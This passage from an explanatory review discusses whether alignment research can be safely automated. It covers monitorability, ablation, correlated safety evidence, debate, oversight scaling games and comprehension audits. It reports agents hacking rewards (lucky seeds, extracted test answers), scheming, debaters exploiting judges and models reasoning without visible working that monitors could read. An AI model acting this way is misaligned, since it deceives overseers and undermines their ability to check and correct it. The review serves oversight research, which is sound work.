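Arcadia reports that in every run it has analysed, the agents' notes also became harder to follow as the run continued. Late in the backdoor task, submission titles were full of abbreviations and experiment names the agents had invented, although the work itself seemed reasonable. A reviewer who cannot understand a note has to trust it, skip it or ask another AI what it means.

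Agents' written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Models can now solve harder problems without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the weaker a clean transcript is as evidence that the model behaved well. Monitoring was easier in the ten-failure study because some of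 the agents plainly wrote what they were doing.

### Ablation and reimplementation

Experiments on the finished method avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on what the agent wrote about its thinking. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method, train again and see how much of the gain disappears. If a method is said to work by correcting the teacher's mistakes, removing the correction step should remove most of the gain. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is wrong.

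Noise increases the number of runs an ablation needs. Suppose that identical runs of a method vary with a standard deviation of 7 points, and one part of the method adds 5 points. A laboratory needs about 16 runs with the part and 16 without it before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Testing every part of a five-part method takes 96 runs, 16 of the full method and 16 with each part removed. At 30 minutes per run, that is 48 hours on one graphics processor, which is the maximum time an agent in the ten-failure study had for its whole search. A laboratory could do this for a winning method but not for every candidate.

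Chen and colleagues ran ablations on the research system. In the search for ways to reduce sycophancy, removing the agents' shared forum lowered the headroom closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access had no detectable effect. They call these results suggestive because they ran each version only once. The complete system's score differed by about six points between the two comparisons, about as much as the apparent effect of removing the forum.

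Ablation shows which parts of a method matter, and reimplementation tests whether the written description accounts for the gain. The agent that found the method writes instructions for it. A different agent follows them without access to the original code or trained model, and the laboratory scores the result. Bertran and colleagues' test for overfitting was an extreme version of this that used summaries of only 32 tokens.

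Reimplementation would affect each hack in the PGR experiment differently. A lucky random seed would no longer help, because the new agent trains its own model. The new agent also wouldn't have the extracted test answers unless the instructions listed them. A method that runs the programs to see which ones work would keep its high score, but the instructions would have to include that step, so a person could read it and reject the method.

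A failed reimplementation is harder to interpret, because the original gain may have been false or the instructions may have left out an important setting. A successful reimplementation can mislead if both agents run on the same model, because the second may fill a gap in the instructions with the same unstated shortcut. Using a different company's model for the second agent reduces this risk.

A laboratory could go further and score only reimplemented methods throughout the search. Agents would then lose points for unclear descriptions, which might keep their notes readable. However, the metric would reward descriptions that another AI can follow, even if people cannot understand them.

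## When the optimiser is more capable than the people who designed the metric

Every check described so far relies on people, who choose the held-out tests, decide which shortcuts count as cheating and judge what a result implies. Experiments with fixed metrics gave mixed evidence on whether a more capable optimiser does more harm. But if agents become better researchers than the people who check them, the checks may also get weaker.

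### The argument for undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed case that this could end badly. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which works with people to study its successor and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys the successor, which helps to assess the next agent. People delegate more of the research each time.

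The argument assumes that no agent deliberately sabotages the work, though agents may still occasionally hack a reward. It builds on the claims that people systematically misjudge many fuzzy tasks in alignment research, and that training for approval leaves errors concentrated where reviewers are worst at catching them.

Suppose 100 of an agent's papers each contain one flaw. In 80 papers the flaw is familiar, and reviewers catch 90% of such flaws. In the other 20 it is subtle, and they catch 10%. Reviewers therefore catch 74 of the 100 flaws. Training then removes flaws at the same rates, 90% of the familiar ones and 10% of the subtle ones, which leaves 8 familiar flaws and 18 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch only 9 of the remaining 26, or 35%.

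The research has improved, because undetected flaws have fallen from 26 to 17. But a laboratory that still believed its reviewers caught 74% of flaws would infer from the 9 they found that only about 3 remained. Optimisation can therefore improve the research while making the laboratory overconfident in it.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily correct this, but might not think to look for it. Models can also recognise an author from subtle clues in a text, so they might detect a test from clues that a human reviewer would never check.

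Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that an agent has learned from vast amounts of data. This is the most speculative premise, since people can understand most of what agents produce today.

People may lose track of the research well before it becomes too difficult for them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers first. They found that code was increasing in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line were falling. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

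### Ten studies and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound, because the studies may share a false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all suggest an agent is not scheming but depend on the same theory of how language models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

Suppose that every study of a safe system comes out favourable. If the system is unsafe, the results depend on an assumption that all the studies share and that has a 90% chance of holding. If the assumption holds, each study independently has a 50% chance of coming out favourable. If it fails, every study comes out favourable.

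An unsafe system therefore passes a single study with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$. If ten studies are favourable, someone who treats them as independent will calculate that they favour safety by

$$\frac{1}{0.55^{10}} \approx 395 \text{ to } 1$$

But an unsafe system can pass all ten in two ways. It can be lucky ten times, which is very unlikely, or the assumption can fail, which has a probability of 10%. The correct odds are

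$$\frac{1}{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 10 \text{ to } 1$$

If the laboratory initially thought the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the mistaken calculation gives a 0.25% chance that it is unsafe, whereas the correct figure is about 9%.

| Favourable studies | Odds if treated as independent | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 20 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
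| 10 | 395 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 20 | 156,000 to 1 | 10.0 to 1 |

More studies of the same kind can never raise the correct odds above 10 to 1. Agents can produce such studies very easily, so the gap between how strong the evidence looks and how strong it is could grow quickly. Testing the assumption would be much more useful. If new work reduced its chance of failing from 10% to 1%, the correct odds from the original ten studies would be about 91 to 1 in favour of safety.

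The calculation is easy only because the example states what the studies share. In practice, agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two are correlated. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

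A laboratory could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to untangle, but it would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes map the links between pieces of evidence in a network of probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but such a map can include only the links that somebody has noticed.

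### Metrics written by agents

Bowkis and colleagues expect that when agents start to write their own metrics, they will also propose whole research programmes. People would then act like a funding body, which reads the results of a grant and decides what to support next.

Suppose an agent proposes to measure honesty by how consistently a model answers rephrased versions of the same question. A model that always tells the same lie gets a perfect score. Other agents then find ten training methods that raise the score, and confirm each one on new questions and larger models. All ten results share the flaw, and these checks do not reveal it because they use the same measure.

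People also write flawed metrics, and a reviewer might well notice this flaw. But flaws in agents' metrics may be harder to notice, and more research may build on those metrics before anyone notices them. There is little direct evidence on this yet. Arcadia's agents did build better backdoor tests than the official one, but backdoors are unusually easy to test for.

A laboratory can reduce the risk by having people, or a different company's model, design a second measure without seeing the first. If a method raises the score on only one of the two measures, the laboratory has a reason to investigate.

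### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people can often check an idea they could not have invented. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. The methods were understandable because they used familiar signals, such as how consistently a model answers.

This counts against the claim that the work is already too difficult for reviewers to check. But it is only an impression of how long checking took and doesn't measure how many errors the checking caught, and none of these researchers had predicted their agents' hacks. They also expect that if laboratories reward only outcomes, agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", and they suggest training agents to make their work legible.

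A laboratory can also avoid many open-ended judgements by working on failures that researchers already understand well. Chen and colleagues note that public benchmarks measure deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and many other failures, so a program can score an agent's progress on them. This approach is good for known failures in current models, and the gains in the ten-failure study mostly transferred. It does not help with failures that nobody has described. Someone must also decide whether the benchmarks together justify deploying a new system, the kind of judgement Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

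*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that this decision is harder in alignment research than in capabilities research. The note describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. A developer who wants an AI to make money can test it with a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the last, but the developer can survive a failure. Alignment research may have no equivalent series of tests. The note says the underlying disagreements are over how much research on current models teaches us about superhuman ones, and whether capabilities will advance smoothly or in jumps.

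*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) is more hopeful. It divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they mostly have to evaluate the work by thinking about it. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

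Laboratories could therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to improve evaluation. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, how training generalises and ways to detect scheming. The results would help people judge the conceptual work.

This answers part of the argument, because an experiment can replace a judgement that people make badly. For example, an agent could plant errors in research and measure which review process finds the most. But somebody still has to decide whether a review process that works on today's agents will work on more capable ones. Carlsmith accepts that such questions are harder, and doubts that AI assistance could let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. Carlsmith also warns that laboratories may not have enough time, and that a scheming agent would require much stronger evaluation. Carlsmith differs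 from Bowkis and colleagues mainly over how much of a safety assessment experiments can settle.

People could also trust agents' research less. If reviewers know that some of it is wrong but not which parts, they can discount all of it, accepting slower progress to avoid false confidence. This is sensible, but choosing the right discount requires a good estimate of the error rate. The laboratory in the example above, which found 9 flaws and missed 17, would have discounted too little.

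### Training on easier tasks

If human approval is unreliable on the hardest tasks, a laboratory can train agents on easier ones and hope that the skill generalises. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a laboratory wants an agent to learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can score those designs reliably, so the laboratory trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

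Predicting experimental results and designing experiments seem to need similar knowledge of what makes models behave honestly. But the agent learns only what the existing tests measure. If a clever model can pass those tests while lying, an agent could predict the results perfectly and still design poor experiments. A laboratory that cannot score experimental designs cannot directly measure whether the agent's skill at prediction has generalised to design.

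Progress on other fuzzy tasks is weak evidence that this problem will go away without further work. Models have become good at writing, for instance, but people can judge writing fairly well, so the improvement may come from good feedback rather than generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory that predicts how training generalises or find a better way to score the harder task, at least on a sample.

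### Debate and decomposition

Researchers in scalable oversight try to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them alone. In decomposition, people judge smaller parts of a question and combine their answers.

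Both approaches assume that the smaller judgements are reliable, but experts could disagree about these too. For example, a safety assessment might include judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a new system. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether that is true of alignment research.

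The parts are also hard to recombine. Debate typically treats a conclusion as following from a chain of steps, so a judge can reject it by finding one bad step. A safety assessment, by contrast, combines many probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten studies, the judge could reach the wrong odds even if a debater defended every study honestly.

Another weakness is that a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that nobody can find its error. Theorists have made progress on this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees for problems that are "sufficiently stable". The protocol covers the same problems as an earlier one but gives a stronger guarantee and is simpler to run. The guarantee would apply to a safety assessment only if the assessment were sufficiently stable in this sense.

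According to Bodkin and colleagues, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### How oversight weakens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the difference in capability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one in each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it gives the overseer's chance of winning as

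$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ the opponent's. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. From the lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
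|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help to identify the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

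These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that ratings in a game rise one for one with general ability, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points both succeed 58% of the time, and three equal steps all succeed 56% of the time. Nesting helps only when the task favours the overseer. Without the 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps both succeed 6% of the time.

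The games differed in which side gained more from greater capability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The percentages are poor estimates of risk in a real laboratory, because the models were only playing an adversary and many of their backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

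Later work suggests that the size of the gap matters less than how the judge uses the help it receives. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, another copy of that model criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge the solution. They compared this with a setup in which the judge saw only the solver's own defence. The last column gives the change in the judge's average $F_1$ score for recognising right and wrong answers.

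| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change due to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points |

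The third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap, yet the critic helped in only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. A laboratory could check both conditions before relying on a critic, although five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

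### Non-experts as judges

To test whether oversight helps people, researchers need questions that the judges cannot answer but someone else can. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

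Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). So debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but more than two in five still chose the false statement. The gain on related questions that the debate had not covered, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

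Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These results matter because a laboratory with more research than people can read will want to use AI judges.

Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In discussions among similar judges, however, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed when the judges were diverse. A panel of copies of one model may therefore add little, for much the same reason that ten studies sharing one assumption add little.

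The debaters in this experiment had not trained against their judges. Carro and colleagues summarise two other 2026 experiments that did involve training. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in maths, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may be a better metric than a single judge's approval, but an agent can still learn to exploit it.

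### Keeping research within people's reach

Laboratories can also try to stop the gap in understanding from growing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and the first agent's score would depend on the accuracy of those predictions. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to consider. But the score rewards reproducing the original conclusions, so an error shared by the original studies would carry over into the new ones.

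Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research, and the people responsible for it explain its design, behaviour and results without AI help. If they cannot, they must stop work on it, and on any release that depends on it, until they can.

An audit like this would catch teams that approve work they have not understood, but it would miss flaws that both the team and the auditor overlook. It does not require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do so. It would block correct research that humans cannot understand, and a company competing with others might be reluctant to accept that.

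### Predicting results that nobody has seen

Researchers can test an AI's scientific judgement by asking it to predict results that came after its training data. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of competing research ideas and asked models which idea in each pair had worked better. Standard models did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers was right 77% of the time.

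On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4% and a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, so its size is uncertain. Training on outcomes alone worked, but training the model to write out its reasoning first left it near chance, so the best predictor gave no argument that a person could check.

By October 2026, standard models had become much better at a related task. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much each of 269 new ideas would change the score on a machine-learning problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results ($R^2 = 0.49$). If gains are normally distributed, picking the idea it ranks highest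 would give about $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the best idea's advantage over the average one. Opus 5.5 was far more accurate on some problems than others, and all five models underestimated large changes.

Even perfect judgement would not produce perfect predictions, because results vary between runs of the same experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. This variation alone gives a prediction error of at least 0.211 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.561 for guessing the best score so far.

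A safety assessment also requires a model's confidence to indicate when it might be wrong. *SciPredict* (April 2026) tested this on predictions of the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80% on those they considered predictable. Some models were more accurate overall than the experts, but their confidence didn't indicate which predictions to trust. Newer models may do better.

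These tests cover one experiment or one comparison at a time, so they do not show whether a model can combine findings that share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this by having agents predict sets of correlated events. They also propose a contest in which one team's agents hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. Either test could measure how well oversight works while experts still know the answers. Once experts no longer know them, a laboratory would have to extrapolate from smaller gaps in capability, as Engels and colleagues did with their fitted lines.
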